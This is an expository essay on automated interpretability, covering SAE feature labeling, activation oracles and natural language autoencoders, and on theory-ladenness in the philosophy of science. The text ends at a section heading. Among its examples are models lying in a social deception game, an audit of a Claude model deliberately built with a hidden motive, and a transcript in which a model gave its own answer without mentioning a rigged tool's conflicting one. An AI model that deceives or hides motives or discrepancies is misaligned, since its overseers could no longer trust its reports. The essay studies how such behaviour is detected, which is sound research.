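# Theory-laden observation when AI systems interpret AI systems

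## How AI systems are used to describe the insides of other AI systems

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers used to look at what made some part of a network respond and write a phrase describing it. Since 2023, language models have taken over much of that work. One model reads records of another model's internal activity and describes them in words, and often a further model grades the description. This raises a problem that philosophers of science have studied in human observers and call theory-ladenness, which means that what an observer reports depends partly on the concepts the observer already had. A model's description of a network might reflect how the describing model categorizes the world rather than how the studied network does.

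Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs the internals of open language models, has a page for feature number 5231 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. A later OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, labeled the feature "phrases related to deception and dishonesty". The page also lists the words that the feature makes GPT-2 more likely to produce. The list starts with "falsely" and includes "fictitious", "omission" and "false", but also "claims", "identities", "billing" and "accounting". A lawyer with that list might have written "fraud allegations", and a bookkeeper "misstatements in records". The page doesn't show whether GPT-2 groups these words as deception, as fraud, or as something English has no word for.

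The wording of the labels matters when someone searches such a catalog for "deception" to catch a model lying. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a social game that rewards lying, and found that most features with machine-written deception labels stayed inactive when the models plainly lied. The labels may have been wrong, or a feature for text about deception may differ from whatever is at work when a model deceives, in which case the label hides the difference.

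### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and thousands in a large model. The model being studied is the target model, and any model that describes, scores or grades findings about it is an interpreting model.

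Many neurons in a network respond to several things that seem unrelated, so researchers look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they can treat as standing for one thing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard. A feature's activity should predict that some concept is present, and it should also causally affect how the model expresses that concept. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and allow that a network may have concepts for which people lack a name. An interpreting model that encounters an unnamed concept must still describe it in words.

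The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to copy an activation by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. If x is the activation, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = Df + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, A, b, D and c are learned, and x̂ is the copy. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training pushes x̂ towards x and at the same time pushes most of f to zero, so that each activation comes out as a sum of a few features from a large list. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the typical size of the list as 16,384 to 262,144 features, with fewer than 1% active on any one input. The SAE behind the GPT-2 page has 24,576, and feature 5231 is active on about four tokens in a thousand.

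This training uses no words. It produced feature 5231 as a column of numbers with an index, and a separate procedure named the feature afterwards.

### Labeling features from text

In that procedure, the interpreting model receives only text on which the feature was active, never the activations themselves. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) published an open version of the pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and later studies have reused it.

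Researchers first ran the target models over 10 million tokens of general text and recorded where each feature was active and how strongly. In a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features were never active in this sample, so there were no examples to label them from.

Next, an interpreting model called the explainer wrote a label for each feature. It received 40 snippets of 32 tokens per feature, with the activating tokens between marks and their strength listed after each snippet. In its prompt, it was addressed as a "meticulous AI researcher" and asked to describe concisely what the snippets shared. One feature was active on "will return to", "quickly circle back", "were forced to retreat" and the word "regression". The explainer described these as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal,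 where a person might have written "going back".

The same explainer can also give the same feature a narrow or broad label, depending on which snippets a researcher chooses to show it. When Paulo and colleagues showed only the strongest examples, the labels were short and specific but didn't fit the feature's weaker activity. Sampling across the whole range produced labels that covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

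Then a scorer tests the label. The scorer is again a language model, and it sees the label but not the feature's activity. In the original method, simulation scoring, it reads a passage and predicts for every token how active the feature is. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activity s and the actual activity a:

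score = cov(s, a) / (σₛ σₐ)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the feature's activity, and a score near 0 means the label did not help predict it.

EleutherAI, the research group behind the open pipeline, illustrates the weakness of this score with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, yet it can still correlate well, because researchers usually compute the score on passages where the feature is active and the wrong uses of "stop" hardly come up. "Stop after don't" is too narrow and misses half the pattern. Two cheaper tests bring in text where the feature is silent or the marks are wrong:

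- In detection, the scorer gets the label and a mix of whole passages, and picks out those on which the feature is active.
- In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, correctly in some passages and at random in others, and the scorer picks out the passages with correct marks.

Paulo and colleagues recommend using both fuzzing and detection because a label that names a common token but omits the necessary context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, they put the cost of scoring 100,000 features at $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, against $18,700 for token-by-token simulation. They also had people rate labels for 81 features, and the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is decent agreement, but it leaves considerable room for people and scorers to judge a label differently.

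All of these scores measure how well a model that reads the label can predict where the feature will be active. The labels "fraud allegations" and "deception" would pick out many of the same passages, so they could score about equally well on feature 5231. Intervention scoring tests the feature's effect on output. Researchers turn the feature up while the target model writes, then measure how much easier this makes it for the scorer to guess the label from the text. Features that scored poorly on fuzzing tended to score slightly better on this test, so some of them may have a clear effect on output but no simple description of the inputs that activate them.

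### The 2023 study and what came after

Simulation scoring was part of the OpenAI study that started this line of work. In May 2023, Bills and colleagues published labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote the labels and scored them. According to *Automated Interpretability*, class notes on the study by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the researchers searched 50,000 passages for each neuron and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated the neuron most.

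OpenAI acknowledged that the results were poor. A little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored 0.8 or more. Most of these neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to make sense of many of the interesting ones. Labels improved slowly as the explainer model grew, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. Scores fell sharply as the target model grew. Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the labels and found high error rates and little causal effect, even among the most confident ones.

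In one experiment in the study, Bills and colleagues took a random direction in the tenth layer, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction so that its activity better matched the scorer's predictions, and repeated the cycle. The average score reached 0.718, compared with 0.147 for ordinary neurons in that layer. The procedure achieves this large gain by searching the target's activations for directions that GPT-4 can describe, so the interpreting model helps choose the feature as well as name it.

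Practice has since moved from neurons to SAE features, and labeling has become much cheaper. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods. The range of interpreting models has widened only modestly. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) tabulates sixteen studies from 2023 on. Language models wrote the descriptions in fourteen of them, and ten of those fourteen relied at least in part on an OpenAI model for this. People wrote the descriptions in the other two, both of which dealt with circuits (groups of components that work together). Much of the published vocabulary for describing the insides of Llama, Gemma and Pythia models therefore comes from GPT-4 and related models.

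Often the same model writes the explanations and scores them. *Group-SAE* (2024), a study of more efficient SAE training, used Gemini 2.0 Flash for both. In newer systems, such as the one in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a model proposes a label, tests it against real SAE activity and revises it, which is closer to how a researcher would work. Kim and colleagues object that such loops are self-referential because a language model still makes the final judgment. In their own tool, three explainers label each feature, and agreement among them counts as a sign of reliability. Because agreement may only reflect shared biases, the tool also uses several scores, and experts then inspect selected cases.

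Sometimes the origin of a label is lost. On Neuronpedia, a feature of the model Qwen3-1.7B has the label "say deception". The page lists the label's author as "unknown", shows no score, and offers a new label from Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Models that read activations directly

A verbalizer does without the snippets. It is an interpreting model that receives the activation itself and describes it in words.

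*Patchscopes* (2024) does this without additional training. A researcher takes an activation from a model reading one text and inserts it into a model reading another, at a point where the natural next word would name whatever is there. Barez and colleagues give the example prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", in which each item is repeated. When the activation replaces the question mark, the receiving model tends to produce a word for what the activation encodes. But the model was not trained to handle activations inserted this way, and its output can distort or lose part of what was encoded.

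LatentQA, a method that Pan and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains one model, the verbalizer, to answer questions about the activations of another, the target. Each training example consists of an activation, a question about it and the right answer. In one example, the target reads an instruction to evoke a brief sense of "triumphant hubris". The question asks how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer is that they highlight "a sense of self-assured victory". A third model, a commercial language model, wrote the instruction, the question and the answer, so the verbalizer learns to describe this kind of activation in that model's words.

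Activation oracles extend the recipe. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to take any number of activations along with a free question. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at an early layer the researchers add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle's training set of about a million examples came from three kinds of source, which differ in who chose the words. Some examples were model-written questions and answers from LatentQA. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive, made from seven existing classification datasets whose makers had picked the categories. For the rest, the oracle had to predict the tokens just before or after the activations, so the right answer was the original text and nobody had written a description.

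The oracles could do more than repeat what they learned in training. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that hint at a secret word but never write it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looks at internals, although it had never trained on activations from such models. The evidence is less clear in other cases. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text. Such an answer can be correct and still be the oracle's own interpretation of the text, in its own categories. Reconstruction cannot fully explain the secret-word result, because the word was not in the text.

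### Natural language autoencoders

All these readers learn from answers that somebody had to supply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a method in May 2026 that mostly avoids this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together, both starting as copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second model, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to rebuild h. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, describes this as a round trip from activation to text and back. The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

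L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR is the reconstructor. To make the result comparable across models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

with h̄ the mean activation. Guessing the mean every time gives 0 and a perfect copy gives 1. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what the constant guess would leave.

A fresh copy of the target produces nonsense when given one of its own mid-network activations as input, because it has never received such an input before, so the verbalizer and reconstructor both need initial training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts at random points, recorded the target's activation at each cut, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to there. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from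 the summary. This stage alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor could rebuild the activation well, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen processors.

To produce the summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted Opus 4.5 to name the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, and suggested types to consider, including grammatical constraints, genre signals and narrative momentum. They write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces "unknown biases", which they did not study carefully. One easily visible trace of Opus 4.5 is its habit of writing short paragraphs with bold topic headings, which lasted through all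 the later training.

It is harder to tell whether Opus 4.5's categories lasted too. The loss has no term for readable English, and in some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising, so the target's activations do not determine the wording by themselves. But FVE roughly doubled after the warm start, and paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered it only a little. The added information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the sentences, even though some of them make false claims about the text. The most natural reading is that Opus 4.5 supplied a starting vocabulary and the target's activations then strongly influenced which parts of it were used. Because the verbalizer is a copy of the target, the clearest way for outside categories to enter is the warm start, whereas a Llama feature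 labeled by GPT-4 is interpreted entirely by a different model.

### Where people used to choose the words

Researchers give this work to models because there is so much of it. At one minute per feature, a person would need more than two years of full-time reading to get through an SAE with 262,144 features, and Kim and colleagues note that studies usually check around a hundred by hand. Using AI to help supervise AI systems when people cannot check everything themselves is called scalable oversight. OpenAI presented its 2023 study as part of a plan of this kind to automate alignment research, and expected the explanations to improve as the models did.

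In both pipelines, then, a model now picks words that a person used to pick:

| Point in the work | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a feature | A researcher read the activating text and wrote a phrase | An explainer writes it |
| Checking the name | People compared the phrase with the text | A scorer predicts activity from it |
| Asking what an activation contains | A researcher chose a property, such as sentiment, and trained a simple classifier to find it | A verbalizer answers in free text |
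| Supplying the training answers | People labeled examples | Often a third model writes them |
| Reading the findings in an audit | A researcher | An AI agent, with another model as grader |

The last row comes from an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 built to have a hidden motive. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model, read the NLA descriptions and wrote a report, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without NLAs. People wrote the rubric, graded 22 reports to tune it, and then froze it for all the runs.

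In other cases people still interpret the descriptions. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers examined a transcript in which the model was given an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the mismatch. The NLA descriptions referred to deception, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that they did so only at the token where the model gave its answer, and not at the tokens before it. They concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy, not planning to deceive. A separate method that traces which features influenced the answer confirmed that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that more than on the tool, but it did not test whether "deception" was the right word for what the model registered.

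## The view that findings carry the interpreter's concepts

Claude Opus 4.6's activations reflected the gap between 491 and 492 in some way, and the verbalizer described it in terms of deception, though someone else might have called it a correction. On one view of science, better methods would not have solved this problem, because anyone who describes a thing has to use concepts they already have. Philosophers developed this view about human scientists, mostly between 1906 and the 1960s, and their arguments go well beyond the claim that people have biases.

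The oldest argument concerns instruments. A physiologist who cuts a nerve root to see whether a limb stops moving can set theory aside for a while and watch the limb. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that a physicist can't do this, because adjusting an instrument or interpreting a reading requires theory. Hanson (1965), in *Patterns of Discovery*, quotes Duhem's example of a laboratory visitor who sees an iron bar swing and a spot of light move along a scale. The physicist says he is measuring electrical resistance, but recognizing resistance in the moving spot requires accepting a body of theory about electricity. Duhem added that chemists who use a thermometer accept the physicist's theories along with it. Similarly, researchers who search a catalog of labeled features accept the assumptions of the SAE and the explainer's way of grouping text.

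Duhem concluded that an experiment tests a whole group of assumptions together. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. According to Duhem, this showed that Newton's system contained at least one error, but not where. Scores for feature labels have the same limitation. If a scorer fails to predict a feature's activity from its label, the label may be wrong, the scorer may have misinterpreted it, the passages may be unusual, or the SAE may have merged two things that the network represents separately.

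Later philosophers turned from instruments to observers, and discussions of their work often conflate four claims. Theory may affect what observers look at, what they perceive, what their words mean, and which results they count as good. These claims differ in their evidence and in how far they apply to a language model.

### Looking and perceiving

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, used "paradigm" for the theories, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. In the chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, he describes how astronomers recorded a star at least seventeen times between 1690 and 1781 in positions where Uranus must have been. One of them saw it on four successive nights without noticing that it moved. William Herschel then noticed that it had a disk and announced a comet. Several months passed before Lexell suggested that it was a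 planet. Kuhn argues that astronomers had only the categories "star" and "comet" ready for such an object. But Herschel also had a much better telescope, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the categories.

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also decide in advance what kind of object they can find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that using an SAE commits researchers to the theory that features are sparse (few are active at once) and linear (each is a fixed direction). Two popular designs, TopK and JumpReLU, add the assumption that a feature's activity is rarely both small and important. If a network stored something along a curve, an SAE could only return it in straight pieces, and the explainer would then label each piece.

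Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't regard this as a defect that researchers could fix. They cite a result by Locatello and colleagues that no method can, in general, separate mixed signals without some assumption about their structure. Such an assumption becomes a problem if it guarantees its own confirmation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment as a harmless case. Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units, but his measurements could have shown that it doesn't. An SAE provides a weaker test of its assumption. A poor copy of the activation would count against the assumption, but the features will be sparse whatever the network is like, because training makes them so.

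Hanson's claim about perception is bolder. He imagines two astronomers watching the dawn together: Tycho Brahe, who thought the sun circled the earth, and Johannes Kepler, who thought the earth moved. The same light reaches their eyes, and they could draw identical pictures of the scene. Yet Tycho sees the sun beginning its daily circuit, while Kepler sees the horizon turning away from a stationary sun. Hanson denies that they see the same thing and interpret it differently, because interpreting is an activity that takes time. A historian can be halfway through interpreting a war, but nobody is ever halfway through seeing a line drawing as a box.

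The experiments usually offered in support of this view are weaker than the argument needs. Bruner and Postman briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts, and people reported ordinary cards until they had seen the trick ones many times. Kuhn used this result but called such experiments only suggestive, because the experimenter knows which card was shown and a scientist has no comparable authority to consult. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes Arthur Worthington, who spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as perfectly symmetrical. After photographs in 1894 showed irregular splashes, he went back to his drawings and found that he had recorded some irregular ones but dismissed them as accidents. Theory had therefore influenced which observations he kept at least as much as what he saw.

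It is also unclear whether Hanson's claim can apply to a language model at all, because he held that seeing is an experience and that cameras and electric eyes are blind. *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation* (Yamaguchi and Sugio, 2025) offers a version that avoids the question of experience. It treats a theory as a limit on which models of the data are admissible, and rejects the simpler idea that a theory is a prior (a degree of belief held before the evidence comes in). Enough evidence can outweigh an unfavorable prior, but it can't favor a hypothesis that was never a candidate. This version fits an explainer quite well, because the explainer has access to the forty snippets only through its own activations and so can't first take in a neutral pattern and then look for a concept to match. Only experiments can show whether this excludes any categories that matter.

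### What the words mean

Paul Feyerabend made the strongest form of the claim about language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, he held that theories determine the meanings of observation sentences, so two people can use the same sentence to make incompatible statements. Kuhn's example is "mass", which is conserved in Newton's physics but can turn into energy in Einstein's. At low speeds, Newtonian and Einsteinian physicists measure it the same way and get the same number, but Kuhn insists that they are not talking about the same thing.

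This can happen with the label "phrases related to deception and dishonesty". The explainer wrote it as a summary of some passages of text, but an auditor who finds it in a catalog may take it to mean that the target model is deceiving someone. The deception features that stayed inactive while models lied show that this reading could be a serious mistake. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace part of the confusion to the word "feature", which sometimes refers to a vehicle (a component inside the network) and sometimes to a content (what that component represents). An SAE supplies only vehicles, and the explainer adds the content, usually without any further evidence that the target treats the passages as alike for the reason given in the label.

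An episode from eighteenth-century chemistry shows the limits of Feyerabend's claim. Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier to test a gas by mixing it with another over water and noting how far the water rose. Priestley took the change as a measure of phlogiston, the substance he thought burning things gave off. Lavoisier came to take it as a measure of oxygen, but he went on reporting the same water levels as Priestley. They could share evidence because they could describe it by the height of the water, which fit both theories. Interpretability also has such a description. A feature is active on the same passages, and with the same strength, whether an explainer labels it "deception" or "fraud".

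### What counts as a good result

A paradigm also includes standards. Kuhn describes how seventeenth-century physicists rejected explanations that appealed to a body's innate tendencies, and how gravity at first looked like such an explanation. Newton and others searched for a mechanism behind gravity and found none. By the middle of the eighteenth century, most physicists had accepted that gravity was innate and no longer counted the missing mechanism as a failure. Kuhn says that when supporters of two paradigms argue, each paradigm more or less satisfies "the criteria that it dictates for itself" and fails to meet some of its opponent's.

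Automated labeling comes close to this situation when one model both writes and scores the labels, because labels that match that model's habits then have an advantage. OpenAI's experiment showed that researchers could adjust a random direction until it suited the scorer. But the activity that the scorer must predict comes from the target, so a label that fits the explainer's habits but not that activity will score badly. When two labels fit the activity equally well, a preference shared by the explainer and scorer could decide which one is kept.

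For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the standard also depends on purpose. An explanation good enough for someone who wants to steer a model roughly may be useless to someone who needs a guarantee about its behavior. They quote a saying they call Dmitry's Koan, that a neural network can be interpreted only "at a given scale of precision". They add that someone must also choose the metric of precision, such as correlation, fuzzing accuracy or fraction of variance explained.

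They still hold that some explanations are better than others. On their account, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, and how well the two match is a fact about the network. A single label has no intermediate steps, so there is very little in it to test against this standard.

### The theory-free ideal and the points of entry

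In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning, like human observation, depends on concepts, and that the "theory-free ideal" of letting patterns emerge from data without anyone's concepts is confused. Machine learning is a form of induction, or reasoning from observed cases to new ones, and treating several observations as cases of the same thing requires a concept of that thing. Andrews also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method does better than every other when averaged over all the possible worlds it might have to learn about, so a method that works well does so because its assumptions suit this world.

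Andrews compares a success and a failure of machine learning in the natural sciences. The success is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers built in a lot of biological theory, giving it evolutionary comparisons between proteins and tailoring its measure of error to the geometry of chemical bonds. The failure comes from the study of gene activity in single cells, where researchers compress high-dimensional data into a two-dimensional plot and identify groups of cells from it. Advocates praise this method as data-driven. When Chari and Pachter (2021) applied it to a simple, known shape, the plot obscured the shape and introduced groupings that weren't there.

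The case shows why calling a method "unsupervised" doesn't establish where its categories came from. The paper that introduced NLAs, for example, calls their explanations unsupervised, yet training began from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries. The case doesn't show that SAEs also produce false groups, since an SAE works differently and the compression to two dimensions caused much of the error.

Andrews finds theory in how researchers formulate a problem, collect the data, design and train the model, and evaluate the result. In the methods for describing activations, the stages are more numerous:

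| Stage | What someone or something has to choose | Whose categories can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What to look for, such as deception | The researchers' |
| Text | Which passages the target reads while researchers record its activity | The researchers' and the original writers' |
| Form of the features | Sparse or not, linear or not, and how many | The SAE designers' |
| Examples | Strongest snippets or a spread, and how long each one is | The researchers' |
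| Prompt | What kind of answer to request | The researchers' |
| Label | The words | The explainer's |
| Verbalizer training | Questions, answers and starting summaries | The dataset makers' and often a third model's |
| Score | The comparison passages and the meaning of the label | The researchers' and the scorer's |
| Revision | Which labels to keep, rewrite or drop | The explainer's and the scorer's |
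| Audit | Which findings to look up and report | The auditing agent's |
| Final grade | The rubric and whether a report meets it | The rubric writers' and the grading model's |

People make many of these choices. A category that enters with the text or the SAE is theory-laden, but it isn't strictly an imported category, which has to come from an interpreting model. The two can combine when a person's choice hides a pattern and the model then supplies the wrong category. For example, 32-token snippets leave out anything further back in the text. If a feature responded to the later pages of a contract, the explainer would have to label it from the nearby words, and would probably choose a familiar topic.

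### One interpreter for millions of features

A defender of automated labeling can fairly point out that human interpreters are theory-laden too. In one respect, replacing them with language models may change very little, because the models learn largely from what people have written. Andrews notes that datasets already contain a good deal of human interpretation before any modeler works with them. When GPT-4 writes "deception", it is using a human word in a mostly human way, and its labels may well be the ones a hurried person would have written.

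The larger change is that there are fewer independent observers. Tycho and Kepler disagreed, which showed others that theory was affecting their observations. If a hundred people each labeled some of a network's features, their biases would differ, and some of the differences would show up as inconsistencies. One explainer model with one prompt has the same biases on every feature. Suppose it tends to name topics when a pattern is grammatical. The catalog would then contain too many topics, and a reader could easily take this for a fact about the target network. Labeling more features would not help, because the new labels would have the same bias. Comparing published catalogs might not reveal the problem either, because GPT-4 and related models wrote so many of the labels.

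GPT-4 is also less well understood than most scientific instruments. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that background beliefs matter even more when machines produce the observations, because the result's credibility then depends on a theoretical understanding of each link in the chain. Physics explains why mercury rises in a thermometer, but nobody has a comparable explanation of why GPT-4 produces the label "deception" rather than "fraud". Finding one would require the kind of interpretability that GPT-4's labels are supposed to provide, so researchers rely on its track record instead, which mostly means the scores.

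Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept human concepts in explanations, and count a human interpreter's prior beliefs as a proper part of the theory, because people need to understand the result. That reason doesn't carry over to models. When a model writes the label, it uses the categories that come most easily to it, and a human reader may have different ones. The readers may also be other models, as in automated audits, and then no person's understanding shapes the words at any stage.

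Researchers can test whether a label depends on the explainer by keeping the target's activations fixed, giving the same snippets to a second explainer and comparing the labels. Kuhn thought scientists could not compare their own observations this way. He argued that a convert to a new paradigm cannot switch back and forth between the two views, and has no higher authority to show that the change was in the observer. With automated interpretation, part of this philosophical dispute can be tested by experiment, although two explainers with similar training could agree and both be wrong.

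### Davidson's objection

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought the strongest form of the view made no sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he attacked the idea that people might have rival conceptual schemes, or different sets of categories for sorting and describing the world. Kuhn and Feyerabend were among his targets. Davidson proposed that having a conceptual scheme means having a language, so two schemes differ only if neither language can be translated into the other. He then asked what could count as evidence that two languages could not be translated.

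If translation failed completely, nobody would have grounds for thinking that the other party was speaking a language. Davidson argued that defining a scheme as whatever organizes experience, or whatever fits it, does not avoid this problem. One can organize a closet only if it contains separate things, such as shirts and shoes, so two people who organize the same experience in different ways must already share some categories. A scheme that fits all the evidence is true, and Davidson held that nobody can make sense of a language being true apart from translating it into a language they know.

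Partial failure doesn't establish a rival scheme either. Suppose a man watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller mast stands. He may have misjudged its position, or he may use "yawl" for boats that other people call ketches. To understand him, a listener has to assume that most of his beliefs are true. The listener can then attribute the remaining difference to a false belief or an unusual use of a word, without supposing a different conceptual scheme. Hanson had already conceded much of this when he wrote that wherever two observers do not see the same thing, there must be a prior sense in which they do.

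Davidson's argument rules out the claim that a target model's categories are so alien that no description of them could ever be right, because nobody would then have a reason to say that the target had categories. The claim about imported categories is much weaker: some labels use a category that comes from the interpreting model rather than the target. Anyone who makes this claim can name both categories and point to text where they differ. For example, a feature labeled "deception" might be active on honest disputes about invoices and inactive on plain lies. The label would then be an ordinary mistake about something both parties can identify, which Davidson's argument allows.

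A network may have a category for which no language has a word, though a paragraph might still translate it. Davidson's argument that nobody could recognize an untranslatable language doesn't apply directly to a network's features, because researchers can record when a feature is active, and what changes when they turn it up, without translating anything.

Researchers still need some reason to say that the column represents anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Harding (2023): the activity must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and the network must be able to misrepresent the property. The third condition brings back the problem of the yawl. Feature 5231 promotes a list of words that includes both "fictitious" and "billing". "Billing" looks like an error if the feature represents deception, but it belongs on the list if the feature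 represents something like irregularities in official records, in which case the label is too broad. Both readings fit the list if different words count as errors under each, so anyone who suspects an imported category has to propose a specific alternative and find text on which the two readings predict different activity.

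## The view that capable systems arrive at the same natural categories

When an explainer model labels GPT-2's feature 5231 "deception", it uses a category from its own training. Whether that category fits depends on how GPT-2 acquired its own. If the world has natural categories, and a system has to learn them to predict well, then two good predictors will learn the same ones independently, and a category taken from one will fit the other. Observers would still interpret what they see through their own concepts, as Hanson and Kuhn said, but competent observers would have much the same concepts.

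Philosophers call a category of this sort a natural kind. It reflects real structure, so what people learn from some of its members also holds for members they haven't examined. John Stuart Mill contrasted phosphorus with white things, which share little besides their color. Chemists kept discovering properties of phosphorus that nobody had in mind when naming it.

### Grue

Goodman (1984) showed why prediction needs good categories with an example of a bad one. An emerald is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time, say the end of 2030, and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. If jewelers have so far examined 10,000 emeralds and found them all green, then all 10,000 are also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, and the same rule (every observed case has the property, so the next one will too)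 leads to both. But if all emeralds are grue, the first new emerald that anyone examines in 2031 will be blue rather than green.

More data would not help, because every green emerald examined before the end of 2030 supports both hypotheses. The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to rule it out either. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the end of 2030 and green otherwise. Green would seem the strange category to someone who grew up with these two words, because they would have to define it as "grue if examined before the end of 2030, and bleen otherwise".

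Feature labels have the same problem. The label "deception" fits a feature's recorded activity exactly as well as "deception in the text the researchers recorded, and recipes everywhere else", so a scorer working from that recording would give both the same score. No explainer would write the second label, and a believer in natural kinds would say this is because it doesn't name a natural kind.

Goodman thought instead that people project "green" and not "grue" onto new cases because they have a long record of using "green" that way, which he called entrenchment. He wrote that the rightness of a category "derives from rather than underlies entrenchment". *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman, 1983) places the roots of valid prediction in "our use of language". If he was right, two models trained on the same text would agree on categories whether or not those categories matched anything outside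 it.

### Quine and Boyd on why some categories work

Goodman left open why some categories become entrenched. Willard Van Orman Quine suggested an answer in a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012). People and other animals have an innate sense of which things are similar. Quine thought natural selection presumably produced this sense, to the extent that it fits the regularities of nature and so leads to successful predictions. An animal that grouped poisonous berries with edible ones would leave fewer offspring.

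People start with an innate sense of similarity and acquire further standards as they grow up, and science eventually adds standards based on theory. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo, and their grouping is the better guide to how it reproduces.

Training shapes a neural network's categories in a similar way. Whenever the network predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts its weights, so categories that lead to bad predictions tend to disappear. But this selection only tests categories on the tasks it rewards. GPT-2's training rewarded it for predicting what people write on the web, so GPT-2 probably has a useful category for stories about deception. That training doesn't make it likely that the category also covers a model's own falsehoods.

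Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds explains why some groupings continue to support predictions. For Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that usually occur together because causes keep them together. Robins resemble each other in build, song and diet because they interbreed and have common ancestors. No single property is essential, so a robin that can't sing is still a robin. Grue lacks this causal support because no process connects a stone's color with the date someone examines it.

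Deception could well be a kind in Boyd's sense. A person who lies has to keep track of two versions of events, avoid checkable details, and explain away contradictions, all because they aim to mislead someone. The category "irregularities in official records" has no such common cause, since a typing error and an embezzlement can leave the same entry in a ledger. A system that predicts text would then gain more from a category for deception, which is some reason to prefer that reading of feature 5231. But this only gives a reason to expect that GPT-2 has the category somewhere, and feature 5231 could still represent something else.

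### The natural abstraction hypothesis

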